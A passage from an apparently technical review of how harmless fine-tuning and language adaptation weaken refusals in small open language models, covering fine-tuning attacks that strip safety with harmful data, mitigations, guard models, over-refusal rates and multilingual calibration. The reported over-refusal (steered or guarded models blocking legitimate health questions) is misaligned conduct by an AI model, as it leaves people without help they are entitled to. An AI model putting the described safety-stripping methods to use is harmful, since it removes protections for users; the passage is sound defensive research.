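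The larger models changed less overall, but a developer could easily miss the changes. Tuning Gemma-3-4B in English made almost no difference, and tuning it in other languages mostly made it refuse more English requests. But its compliance with requests in the tuning language rose sharply, and quadrupled in Portuguese. A developer who adapted this model to Portuguese and ran only the standard English test would have concluded that it had become safer. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English whatever the tuning language, but its compliance in the tuning language rose for only four of the nine languages.

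The tuning language could determine whether a model refused a particular request. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B refused an English request in all three runs after English tuning but answered the same request in all three runs after Chinese tuning.

A rise in compliance is harder to interpret in the tuning language than in English. Before tuning, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 13.2% of the Portuguese requests and 34.5% of the English ones, and part of that gap may come from weak Portuguese. If tuning on 1,000 Portuguese examples improved the model's Portuguese, some of the new harmful answers may have replaced confused answers rather than refusals. A malicious Portuguese speaker gets more help in either case, but only a lost refusal means that tuning damaged the safety training. The English results don't have this problem because the models were already fluent in English.

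### Capability and tuning strength

Perhaps tuning just damages the model, and refusals suffer along with everything else. To test this, Hawkins and colleagues gave every model TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a standard multiple-choice knowledge test, and compared the change in its score with the change in harmful compliance. The two moved together in some models and apart in others:

- In Gemma-3-1B, and more weakly in Llama-3.2-3B, compliance rose along with the test score.
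- In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while the score fell.
- In Gemma-3-4B and both Qwen models, compliance generally fell while the score rose or stayed level.

The models didn't get worse at predicting ordinary English text either. General damage is therefore a good explanation for the change in refusals only in Qwen3-0.6B. A developer also can't assume from a good knowledge-test score that a model's refusals are intact.

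In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested the damage explanation more directly. They tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic grader then flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests as unsafe or borderline, up from 5.2%. The English rate showed no detectable change. The researchers also made two random changes to the parameters, each as large as the change from tuning. Neither raised the Korean rate, so the direction of the change must matter, not just its size.

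The researchers also tested the model with only a quarter of the tuning change applied. It did its ordinary tasks about as well as before, but the Korean rate still rose by 4 points. This result is less certain, because the rise could not be distinguished from chance once the researchers subtracted the change in the share of harmless requests whose Korean answers the grader flagged. That share rose by only 0.8 points, which was itself too little to distinguish from chance. In another experiment, they tuned the model to summarize news. Its summaries improved a great deal, its general task score fell, and the Korean rate rose by 4.5 points.

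Perhaps Hawkins and colleagues simply tuned too hard. In their main experiments, they set the LoRA scaling ratio $\alpha/r$ to 8, which makes the correction count heavily. They repeated part of the work with a ratio of 2:

| Model | Before | Tuned in English (ratio 2 / 8) | Tuned in Portuguese (2 / 8) | Tuned in Hindi (2 / 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 44.1% / 65.5% | 36.8% / 72.0% | 44.8% / 76.8% |
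| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 35.0% / 38.4% | 42.1% / 49.5% | 43.0% / 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 66.8% / 69.8% | 68.6% / 72.5% | 46.0% / 36.5% |

These are rates for English requests. Gentler tuning made the changes in Gemma and Llama smaller but didn't remove them, so tuning strength affects the size of the problem but isn't its only cause. The differences between languages were less consistent. With gentle tuning, Gemma lost about as much from English data as from Hindi data, and less from Portuguese. In Llama, English tuning remained almost harmless, while Hindi and Portuguese added about 8 points.

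Longer tuning didn't steadily weaken refusals. Three passes through the data gave much the same results in English as one. After five passes, compliance often dropped to zero, which Hawkins and colleagues attributed to the models collapsing.

### Safety-direction drift

To look for a cause inside the models, Hawkins and colleagues used the same kind of measurement as the refusal direction described earlier. They took 44 harmful requests, one per SORRY-Bench topic, and 44 harmless ones, all in English. At a given layer $\ell$, the difference between the two groups' average activations is the "safety direction" $v_\ell$, which shows how the layer separates the two kinds of request. They computed it in the original model and again in the tuned one. The drift is the difference between the two:

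$$\Delta v_\ell = v_\ell^{\text{tuned}} - v_\ell^{\text{base}}$$

They chose the layer four-fifths of the way through each model because the tuned and original models generally differed most around there. The drift is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they reduced it to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They then compared the length of the reduced drift with the change in compliance on English requests.

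In the two Llama models, compliance rose most when drift was smallest, and models that had drifted further refused about as often as before. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, by contrast, refusals increased when drift was small, and compliance returned to its original rate when drift was larger. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B showed no consistent pattern.

English tuning caused the largest drift in five of the six models, yet it often changed compliance the least. Hawkins and colleagues infer that English data changes the model substantially but preserves its separation between harmful and harmless requests. They propose that data in another language causes a smaller change that disrupts this separation without rebuilding it, leaving the model in an uncertain state when it processes a harmful English request. In their account, this uncertainty leads Llama models to answer and the 4-billion-parameter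 Gemma and Qwen models to refuse. They don't explain why the families differ. The companies used different training data and methods, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

The measurement is also limited because it captures the length of the drift but not its direction. Suppose harmful and harmless requests lie 3 units apart in the original model. Narrowing the gap to 2 and widening it to 4 both count as a drift of 1, though the first should weaken refusals and the second strengthen them. The study covers only nine tuning languages per model, and English, which has a long drift and stable refusals, could produce much of the trend on its own. The evidence is also correlational, since Hawkins and colleagues didn't change the drift in a model to see whether its refusals changed too.

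### Irish, Swahili and the lack of low-resource data

The study doesn't show that adapting a model to a low-resource language is riskier than adapting it to Spanish. Hawkins and colleagues ranked the nine languages by Joshi and colleagues' resource classes and compared the ranking with the change in compliance using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

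In Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, compliance with requests in the tuning language rose more for languages with more data (correlations of 0.84 and 0.70). The other four models showed no clear relationship, and none of the six did on English requests. The two positive results could be due to chance, since the researchers ran 12 such tests on nine languages, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. If they are real, they fit the findings on Yoruba and Pidgin, where models gave more harmful answers in the language they handled better.

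Irish is the only language in the study from class 2, which also includes Swahili, Amharic and Zulu, and it has the worst data. Native speakers checked a tenth of each translated training set and judged 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate, compared with 1% or 2% for every other language. The automatic translations of the models' Irish answers were accurate only 74% of the time, so the grader often scored inaccurate text. When Irish tuning had an unusual effect, as in Gemma-3-1B, it is impossible to tell whether the language or the bad translation caused it.

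Among the other languages, Hawkins and colleagues found no clear link between translation accuracy and the effect on safety, although reviewers rated 86% of the Portuguese examples fully accurate and 59% of the Tagalog ones. The Irish problem may be more relevant for African languages, because developers working on them also rely on machine translation, as Awarri did for part of the N-ATLaS data.

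None of the nine languages was African. Nikkumbh and colleagues did test Swahili, but without training on it. They wrote beforehand that they expected Swahili refusals to fall anyway.

| Language of requests | In the training data | Refused before | Refused after | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 71.1% | 65.8% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| Korean | Yes | 59.8% | 49.5% | 5.2% | 17.9% |
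| Chinese | Yes | 66.3% | 58.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Swahili | No | 50.9% | 41.6% | 6.2% | 6.5% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data that contained no Swahili lowered Swahili refusals by 9.3 points (95% interval 5.2 to 13.7), so a developer can weaken refusals in a language without training on it. Similarly, when the researchers replaced all the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones, the share of flagged Korean answers rose just as much. The effect may depend on the data, because they detected no fall in Swahili refusals after tuning on a smaller set that people had written or edited.

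What replaced the Swahili refusals is less clear. The grader flagged hardly any more answers as harmful than before. The model may have become vague or confused rather than harmful, or the grader may be bad at reading Swahili. Nobody on the team spoke Swahili, so they checked the grader against English translations of the answers, and it fell short of their 80% minimum for agreement. When they translated the answers it had not flagged and had it judge them again, the flagged share went from 17.9% before tuning to between 25% and 29% after. Nobody checked those translations, and a second reading can only add flags. The fall in refusals is the firmer result, though it depends on the same grader.

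Even in Korean, where the grader met the minimum, the grader's scores overstated the change. Three native speakers from outside the team, who read answers without knowing which model had written them, found a rise of 6 to 10 points, compared with the 14 points measured by the grader. Hawkins and colleagues used a different automatic grader and didn't check it this way, so their rates may also be too high or too low, although a rise from 30% to 77% is unlikely to be a grading error.

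Quantization can add to the damage. When Nikkumbh and colleagues loaded their tuned model in a common 4-bit format, the grader flagged another 4.8% of its Swahili answers.

### Does safety depend on language at all?

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, argue that models store safety independently of language. If so, tuning in one language should affect refusals in all of them. Their experiments used harmful data on purpose. They tuned Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, all in a single language, and then tested nine. For Qwen, English data alone had these effects:

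| Language of requests | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% |

They then estimated, for each language, which fifth of the model's parameters mattered most to the loss of safety, and counted how many of these parameters the languages shared. In Qwen, the English set shared 90.5% of its parameters with the Italian set and 67.7% with the Bengali set. Two random sets would share 20%, but sets from the same tuned model overlap more than that simply because they come from the same model. A fairer baseline is therefore the 36.2% that the English set shared with the parameters that mattered most for harmless English instructions. In Llama, the overlap between languages was 98.9% after English tuning but only about 70% after French or Hindi tuning, compared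 with roughly 50% for harmless instructions. This is good evidence that languages share many of the parameters that safety depends on, though some may not be shared.

The results of Hawkins and colleagues fit a refusal mechanism that is partly shared across languages. Tuning on Portuguese data changed Llama's refusals in English, which couldn't happen if each language had separate safety training. A fully shared mechanism should move compliance in the same direction in every language, but after Hindi tuning, Llama-3.2-1B complied more often in English and less often in Hindi. Gemma-3-4B showed the reverse for several tuning languages, refusing more often in English and less often in the tuning language.

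The type of data probably explains much of the disagreement. Harmful examples train the model directly against refusing, and a strong change to a mechanism that languages share affects all of them. Harmless examples affect refusals only by accident, so their effect is weaker and its direction less predictable. Aziz and colleagues found that the signal that triggers a refusal is already weaker in some languages before fine-tuning. The same small change could therefore take the signal below the level needed for refusal in Korean but not in English. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for both sets of results.

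Poppi and colleagues also tested Defne, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that a community developer had tuned on Turkish instructions. This ordinary adaptation seems to have done little harm. Before any attack, Defne gave harmful answers to 0.9% of requests in English and 7.4% in Bengali, compared with 1.3% and 9.5% for the original Llama. Its rate in Turkish was 2.9%. An answer counted as harmful only if two automatic graders both classified it that way, and the count would miss a refusal that turned into nonsense. Still, the result shows that adapting a model to a new language doesn't always cause a large loss of safety.

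### Models adapted to African languages

No published test appears to measure refusals before and after someone adapts a model to an African language with harmless data, and the closest studies each lack something important.

In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) adapted Gemma 3 to Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, through continued pretraining and instruction tuning. They then compared the result with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma. At 4 billion parameters, the adapted model scored 48.7 on a test of social bias, compared with 59.3 for Google's model, and 42.5 on a test of recognizing toxic statements, compared with 81.5 (higher is better on both). Its rate of toxic text was 4.79, compared with 0.35 for Google's model.

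These are large losses, but all three tests are in English and none measures refusals. The Chichewa model also started from Google's pretrained version of Gemma, before any safety training. The comparison therefore shows what a developer misses by starting from that version, not whether tuning weakens refusals. Zamir and colleagues recovered most of the difference by blending the Chichewa model's parameters with those of Google's tuned version.

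*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B's refusals in Hausa before and after tuning, but the tuning used examples of refusals and was meant to improve safety. The model's refusal rate on 500 harmful Hausa requests was 100% both times. Before tuning, however, the LLM judge rated the language of 96.2% of these "refusals" as low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the request at all. Because incoherent answers already counted as safe, a count like this couldn't have shown whether harmless Hausa data weakened real refusals in this model.

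Reviews of AfriqueQwen, a Qwen model adapted to African languages, are also a warning sign. Native speakers who read its answers for Oppong and colleagues noted that it often complied with harmful requests in English, while they judged Qwen2.5's English safety to be good. They gave impressions, not rates, and the study didn't compare one model before and after adaptation, so AfriqueQwen may have lost its refusals or never had any.

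Results from other languages are a rough guide at best, partly because the models differ in size. N-ATLaS has 8 billion parameters and UlizaLlama has 7 billion, while the main experiments of Hawkins and colleagues used models of at most 4 billion. In a smaller trial, they tuned Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on English and Hindi, using the gentler setting. After tuning, Llama again complied with more harmful English requests, and the Qwen models complied with fewer. But English data raised Llama's compliance more than Hindi data did, while the reverse was true for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. The riskier tuning language can therefore change with size, even within a model family.

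The amount of training differs even more. Eyembe tuned Gemma2-2B-Swahili-IT on 67 times as many examples as Hawkins and colleagues used, and Awarri used over 900,000 for N-ATLaS. Nobody knows whether refusals keep declining, level off or partly return with that much training.

Eyembe's model would be a good one to test. It started from the version of Gemma 2 that Google had already trained to refuse, and anyone can download both models. A researcher could give both the same harmful requests in Swahili and English, and have Swahili speakers judge whether each answer was a refusal, usable help or nonsense.

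## Methods for keeping or restoring refusals

Mixing refusal examples into the tuning data is the best-supported way to keep a model's refusals, and it needs fewer resources than most other methods. In an English experiment, replaying 250 of these examples cut a Llama model's unsafe answers from 66.0% to 0.5%. In Swahili, English safety examples helped a Llama model but not a Qwen model of the same size. Developers can also filter the data before tuning, repair the model afterwards, or have a second model screen the messages.

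### Filtering the training data

Some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others, so a developer can rank the data by risk and drop the riskiest examples. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, built a filter called MMSafe that does this for multilingual data. To find the layers that affect refusals, they turned each layer's output down and then up by 20% and compared how many harmful requests the model refused. They used 2,000 requests in each of 18 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 mattered in most languages, while layers 12 to 14 stood out in Japanese and Korean.

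At each chosen layer $\ell$, the filter compares a training example's activations $r_\ell(x)$ with the averages for known unsafe and safe answers:

$$s_\ell(x) = \cos\big(r_\ell(x),\, c_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\big) - \cos\big(r_\ell(x),\, c_\ell^{\text{safe}}\big)$$

A higher score means the example looks more like the unsafe answers. Each example's total score is its score at one layer shared by all languages plus its average score at two layers specific to its language. The researchers kept the lowest-scoring 20% of the data and used it to tune four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA.

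These models gave 61% fewer unsafe answers on average than models tuned on a random 20% of the data. The reduction was 39% for Aya, a general instruction dataset in 65 languages, and 82% for safe examples from a safety collection. The safe examples may include many refusals, in which case the filter worked partly by selecting refusals to train on. Li and colleagues didn't count refusals of harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the models became overcautious.

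Math, coding and language scores stayed close to those of the untuned models, but they were not compared with scores from models tuned on all the data. Discarding 80% of 200,000 examples may have little effect on what a model learns, but discarding the same share of a small Hausa dataset could remove much of what it needs. The filter also gave high scores to harmless text with alarming words, so in a health dataset it might drop questions about poisoning or bleeding.

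Finding the layers, tuning, and testing took about 100 GPU hours. None of the 18 languages comes from sub-Saharan Africa, so for Swahili or Hausa the filter uses only the shared layer unless the developer repeats the search with harmful requests in that language.

### Adding safety examples during tuning

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting and use methods from continual learning, which studies how to train a model on new tasks without it forgetting earlier ones. They trained Llama 2 7B to refuse with 10,000 examples, then tuned it on English math problems.

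| Method | How it protects refusals | Unsafe answers | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 24.8 |
| EWC | Penalizes changes to important parameters | 44.8% | 23.8 |
| MagMax | Merges the safe and tuned models | 16.0% | 22.8 |
| LwF | Keeps internal states close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 20.4 |
| A-GEM | Corrects updates that conflict with stored refusals | 0.9% | 22.6 |
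| DER | Replays stored refusals | 0.5% | 22.0 |

DER, short for dark experience replay, had the best overall balance across their tests. It stores some refusal examples along with $z$, the raw scores that the safe model gave each possible next token. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{loss on the new data} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's scores for a stored example. The second term grows as the model drifts from its earlier behavior on those examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters.

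The side effects appeared in a harder test, where 10% of the tuning data was harmful. DER kept unsafe answers to 2.3%, but the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary tuning. LwF refused 3.0% of these requests and kept unsafe answers to 2.7%, but it failed when the harmful share rose to 20%. Mixing safety examples into the data cut unsafe answers from 76.7% to 5.8%. Alssum and colleagues don't give the rate of mistaken refusals before tuning, so it's unclear how many of DER's mistaken refusals were new.

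Adapting a model to a new language differs from teaching it math. The researchers replayed examples from the data that had taught the model to refuse, but a developer who starts from Llama or Gemma doesn't have Meta's or Google's safety data and must use a substitute. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) could also interfere with adaptation, since it resists changes to how the model internally represents the new text, and a model needs to make those changes to learn Hausa.

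Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 70,000 to 80,000 Swahili instructions, with and without 2,000 English safety examples. The safety examples lowered the share of unsafe answers from 58.5% to 42.6% as scored by one LLM judge, and from 17.8% to 12.7% as scored by another. The examples made no clear difference on Qwen3 8B.

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), supervised tuning and DPO also failed to make Qwen3 8B safer in Swahili. The model gave unsafe answers to 94.9% of harmful requests before safety training, 96.2% after supervised tuning and 94.9% after DPO. In Thai, supervised tuning lowered the rate from 9.5% to 2.5%. Qwen3's poor Swahili may be part of the problem, although in Shin and Hwang's tests the model scored slightly higher than Llama on Swahili reading comprehension (52.3 against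 49.3) and lower on math.

Safety training in many languages looks more promising. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) built safety examples from templates in 43 languages. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe answers from 4.3% to 1.6% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

A developer who has no refusals in Hausa might ask a stronger model to write some, a form of distillation, but training on them can make the developer's model easier to attack. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train open multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, the share of successful attacks rose by up to 16.6 percentage points. The proposed explanation is that some of the refusals were ambiguous, so the models did not learn clearly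 when to refuse and when to help. Removing the ambiguous refusals reduced the damage.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a safety dataset in ten African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Swahili. Grok 3 wrote two safe and two unsafe requests for each of several hundred local scenarios, with suitable answers. Google's software translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. Because each scenario has both safe and unsafe requests, a model trained on the dataset can't learn to refuse just because a topic sounds dangerous.

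The researchers tuned two small models on this data. Before tuning, Tiny Aya Earth had often failed to help because its answers were garbled. After tuning, an LLM judge found that it gave more proper refusals. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B also improved when it was trained on requests and answers alone, but not when it had to state a safety label and category first.

### Copying layers and editing weights

A developer whose model has already lost its refusals can try to copy them from a safer one. Shin and Hwang start with a model and two tuned versions of it, one tuned on Swahili and the other on English safety examples. They measure how much each tuning changed every attention and feed-forward block, relative to the block's size and to the total change. The merged model takes each block from the version in which it changed more, or averages the two if the changes were similar. Merging requires no training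 beyond the tuning that produced the two versions.

The table gives the share of unsafe answers in Swahili, first as judged by Gemma 3 27B and then by Qwen3Guard.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.9% / 14.7% | 72.9% / 27.2% |
| Tuned on Swahili | 58.5% / 17.8% | 73.4% / 27.9% |
| Tuned on Swahili and safety examples | 42.6% / 12.7% | 73.0% / 29.2% |
| Merged block by block | 44.3% / 13.1% | 73.0% / 29.4% |

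Merging therefore did no better than mixing safety examples into the Swahili data from the start. Merging is mainly useful to someone who has a finished Swahili model and can't repeat the tuning. The merged Llama model scored only slightly lower on general Swahili tests, but the study didn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

The first two rows come close to the missing test of harmless adaptation to an African language, though they measure unsafe answers instead of refusals. With 315 requests, the small rise after Swahili tuning could be due to chance. In Korean, the share of Llama's answers that Gemma counted as unsafe rose from 37.8% to 57.9% after tuning at ten times the learning rate.

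The two judges disagree too much for either percentage to be reliable as an absolute level. In a check of 50 Swahili answers, Gemma agreed with human reviewers 64% of the time and Qwen3Guard 70%. *How I Aligned Your Model* used a third judge on the same Llama model and benchmark. It reported an average of 4.3% unsafe answers across three languages, so the Swahili rate was at most 12.9%, even if the other two had none.

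Weight editing changes far less of the model. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, look for "safety neurons", units that respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests, and change only the weights feeding into them. The edit $\Delta W$ minimizes

$$\lVert X_{\text{low}}\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert X_{\text{safe}}\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2$$

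Here $X_{\text{low}}$ holds the activations for harmful requests in the low-resource language, and $D$ is the gap between the neurons' responses to those requests and to English ones. The first term closes that gap, the second limits the effect on harmless requests, whose activations are $X_{\text{safe}}$, and the third keeps the edit small. A formula gives the edit directly, so the developer doesn't need to train the model but does need translated harmful and harmless requests.

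In Llama 3.2 3B, the edit reduced unsafe answers in Bengali from 110 to 65 out of 313, but in Hebrew they rose from 39 to 46. Liang and colleagues tested eight languages, none of them African. The edit mostly preserved math and knowledge scores, but the results depend heavily on which harmless examples are used. When they left out one of their two sets of harmless examples in a 1-billion-parameter model, its math score fell from about 18 to 0.1 and it gave more unsafe answers than before the edit. They didn't measure mistaken refusals either.

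### Steering refusals at run time

The push toward refusal is often weaker in low-resource languages. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, strengthens it while the model runs. Faruna computes the refusal direction $\hat v$ from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English requests, then adjusts the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \max\big(0,\ \alpha - \langle h, \hat v\rangle\big)\,\hat v$$

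The method raises activations along the refusal direction to the level $\alpha$ if they fall below it, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. It needs no training and uses text in the target language only for testing.

The method's weakness is that its formula treats every request alike. If a harmful and a harmless request both start below $\alpha$, they end up at the same level, which erases any difference between them along that direction. The results for Qwen2.5 7B at the strongest setting show how much this can matter.

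| Language | Harmful requests refused, before | After | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% |

In Hausa and Swahili, the steered model refused harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones. The Igala results look much better, but Faruna read a sample of the answers and found that most "refusals" from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were statements of uncertainty about the language. Llama 3 8B became useless in this test, refusing 96% to 100% of harmless requests.

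Llama 3.1 70B refused nearly every harmful request in the four Nigerian languages, and most of the refusals Faruna read in Yoruba and Igala were genuine. But Faruna didn't count its refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything could get the same score. The effect on knowledge is also uncertain, because Mistral 7B lost 0.98 points on a knowledge test at a strength of 2, but its best refusal results needed a strength of 25.

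### Guard models around the adapted model

Developers can add a guard model without changing the adapted model. The guard checks the user's request, the answer, or both, and the service blocks whatever the guard flags. Running the guard takes extra memory and time for every message, but a developer can replace it without retraining anything else.

Most guards do poorly in African languages. Azime and colleagues tested several on the AfriGuard requests, and nearly half scored 53.1 or lower out of 100 on F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while most others flagged too many harmless ones.

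The team also trained its own guard, which has 270 million parameters and is small enough to run on cheap hardware. It was competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times larger. But ShieldGemma is a weak baseline, since it scored only 53.1 in the African languages, while AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, which isn't a specialized guard, scored 90.6 on the same task.

UbuntuGuard, despite its name, is a benchmark for guards. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, began with questions written by health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules, and other models wrote conversations that follow or break the rules. The guard must tell which is which. These are some of the F1 scores, averaged over ten African languages where the text is not in English:

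| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |

The best guards worked better when the rules were left in English, although poor machine translation of the rules may partly explain this. Native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages.

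Even a fairly accurate guard can block many legitimate questions if harmful ones are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 messages to a clinic's service is harmful, and the guard catches every harmful message but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would block about 50 harmless messages for every harmful one.

### Choosing a method for an African language

| Method | Data needed in the target language | African languages tested | Refusals of harmless requests |
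|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Tuning data; harmful requests to find its own layers | Swahili, within an average | Not measured |
| Replay (DER) | Unknown, tested only in English | None | 9% to 16% of tricky requests |
| Mixing in safety examples | None if the examples are in English | Swahili, and ten languages with AfriGuard | Not measured in the Swahili test |
| Merging | Tuning data | Swahili | Not measured |
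| Weight editing | Harmful and harmless requests | None | Not measured |
| Refusal anchoring | None | Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Igala, Swahili | 0% to 50% on Qwen2.5 7B |
| Guards | Labeled requests to train one | Ten in each benchmark | Included in F1 |

For a developer who hasn't started tuning, the case is strongest for mixing in safety examples. This method is simple, it matched or beat merging in Swahili, and AfriGuard supplies both refusals and harmless requests on the same topics. The Qwen3 results are a reason to test it on the chosen model before relying on it. Refusal anchoring covers the most Nigerian languages, but its results in Hausa are too poor for a health service, where most questions are legitimate.

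None of these experiments tested whether the repaired model gives correct medical answers. UbuntuGuard includes conversations about health, but it scores only whether the guard model detects rule violations.

### Why refusals can't fix a wrong drug recommendation

Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, working in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Asking which product is safe is harmless, so a model with perfect refusal behavior should answer. The failure is in the model's information about the product or its interpretation of the Hausa name.

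The same is true when a mother asks how much malaria medicine to give her child. If the model gives ten times the right dose, better refusals won't correct the answer. Making the model refuse more often might block the wrong dose, but it would also block the right one and leave the mother without guidance.

A guard that checks answers could catch some of these errors if its rules cover them. For example, a rule could forbid giving a child's dose without first asking for the child's weight. But to detect a wrong dose, the guard would need the medical knowledge that the adapted model lacks, and would have to apply it in Hausa.

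## Whether confidence tracks accuracy outside English

Wrong answers do less harm if the model signals which answers to doubt, because a nurse can then check those. In most tests, this signal is less reliable outside English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the accuracy of 25 large open models was on average 3.5 percentage points lower outside English, but their confidence was only 1.8 points lower. As a result, a confidence threshold that lets through 50 errors per 1,000 accepted answers in English lets through 94 in Swahili and 100 in Tamil. These figures come from general benchmarks, not medical trials.

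### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the model's $n$ answers by confidence into groups called bins, then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

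where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence averages 90%, and it gets 42 right, or 70%. On the other 40 its confidence averages 50%, and it gets 18 right, or 45%. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14%.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and it can be perfect even when the model's confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer, so its ECE is zero. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

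Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probability that the model assigns to each option, which is easy with an open model. They can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Or they can use the wording of the answer, which may include a number ("80% sure") or a hedge ("probably") and is the only one of these measures that a patient sees.

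In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared these methods in seven languages, none of them African. The model's own probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, hedges, and finally stated numbers. In 16 African languages, Grimbly measured an expected calibration error of 43% for probabilities and 56% for stated confidence. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated.

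### The study of more than 100 languages

*On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues, 2022) reported poor calibration in low-resource languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to eight families of recent models and more than 100 languages, using a knowledge test in 15 languages and a reading test in 122 language varieties. On the knowledge test, the expected calibration error of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other 14 languages. Seven of the eight families were better calibrated in English. The exception, Olmo3, was poorly calibrated in every language.

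| LLaMA3 in | Answers right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 68.0% | 44.2% | 4.6% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 52.0% | 52.6% | 39.0% | 18.2% | 71.7% |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 34.2% | 30.3% | 23.8% | 61.1% |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 31.5% | 28.7% | 8.2% | 58.0% |

LLaMA3's confidence differed by only 3 or 4 points between right and wrong answers in Swahili and Yoruba, compared with 24 points in English. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was still lower in Yoruba than in Spanish, because its low confidence matched an accuracy barely better than guessing.

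Aya was too confident in every language, including English, while LLaMA3 was mostly underconfident outside English. In Japanese, LLaMA3 was right 43% of the time with an average confidence of 24%. If the probabilities of four options add up to 100%, the highest must be at least 25%, so LLaMA3 must have put some probability on tokens that weren't options. Part of its apparent underconfidence may therefore come from trouble with the answer format. Mistral may have had similar trouble in Bengali, where it got 0.1% of the questions right, when guessing would get 25%. The format can't explain the whole gap with English, because Zhou and colleagues still found one under two other scoring methods and when LLaMA3 wrote its own answers.

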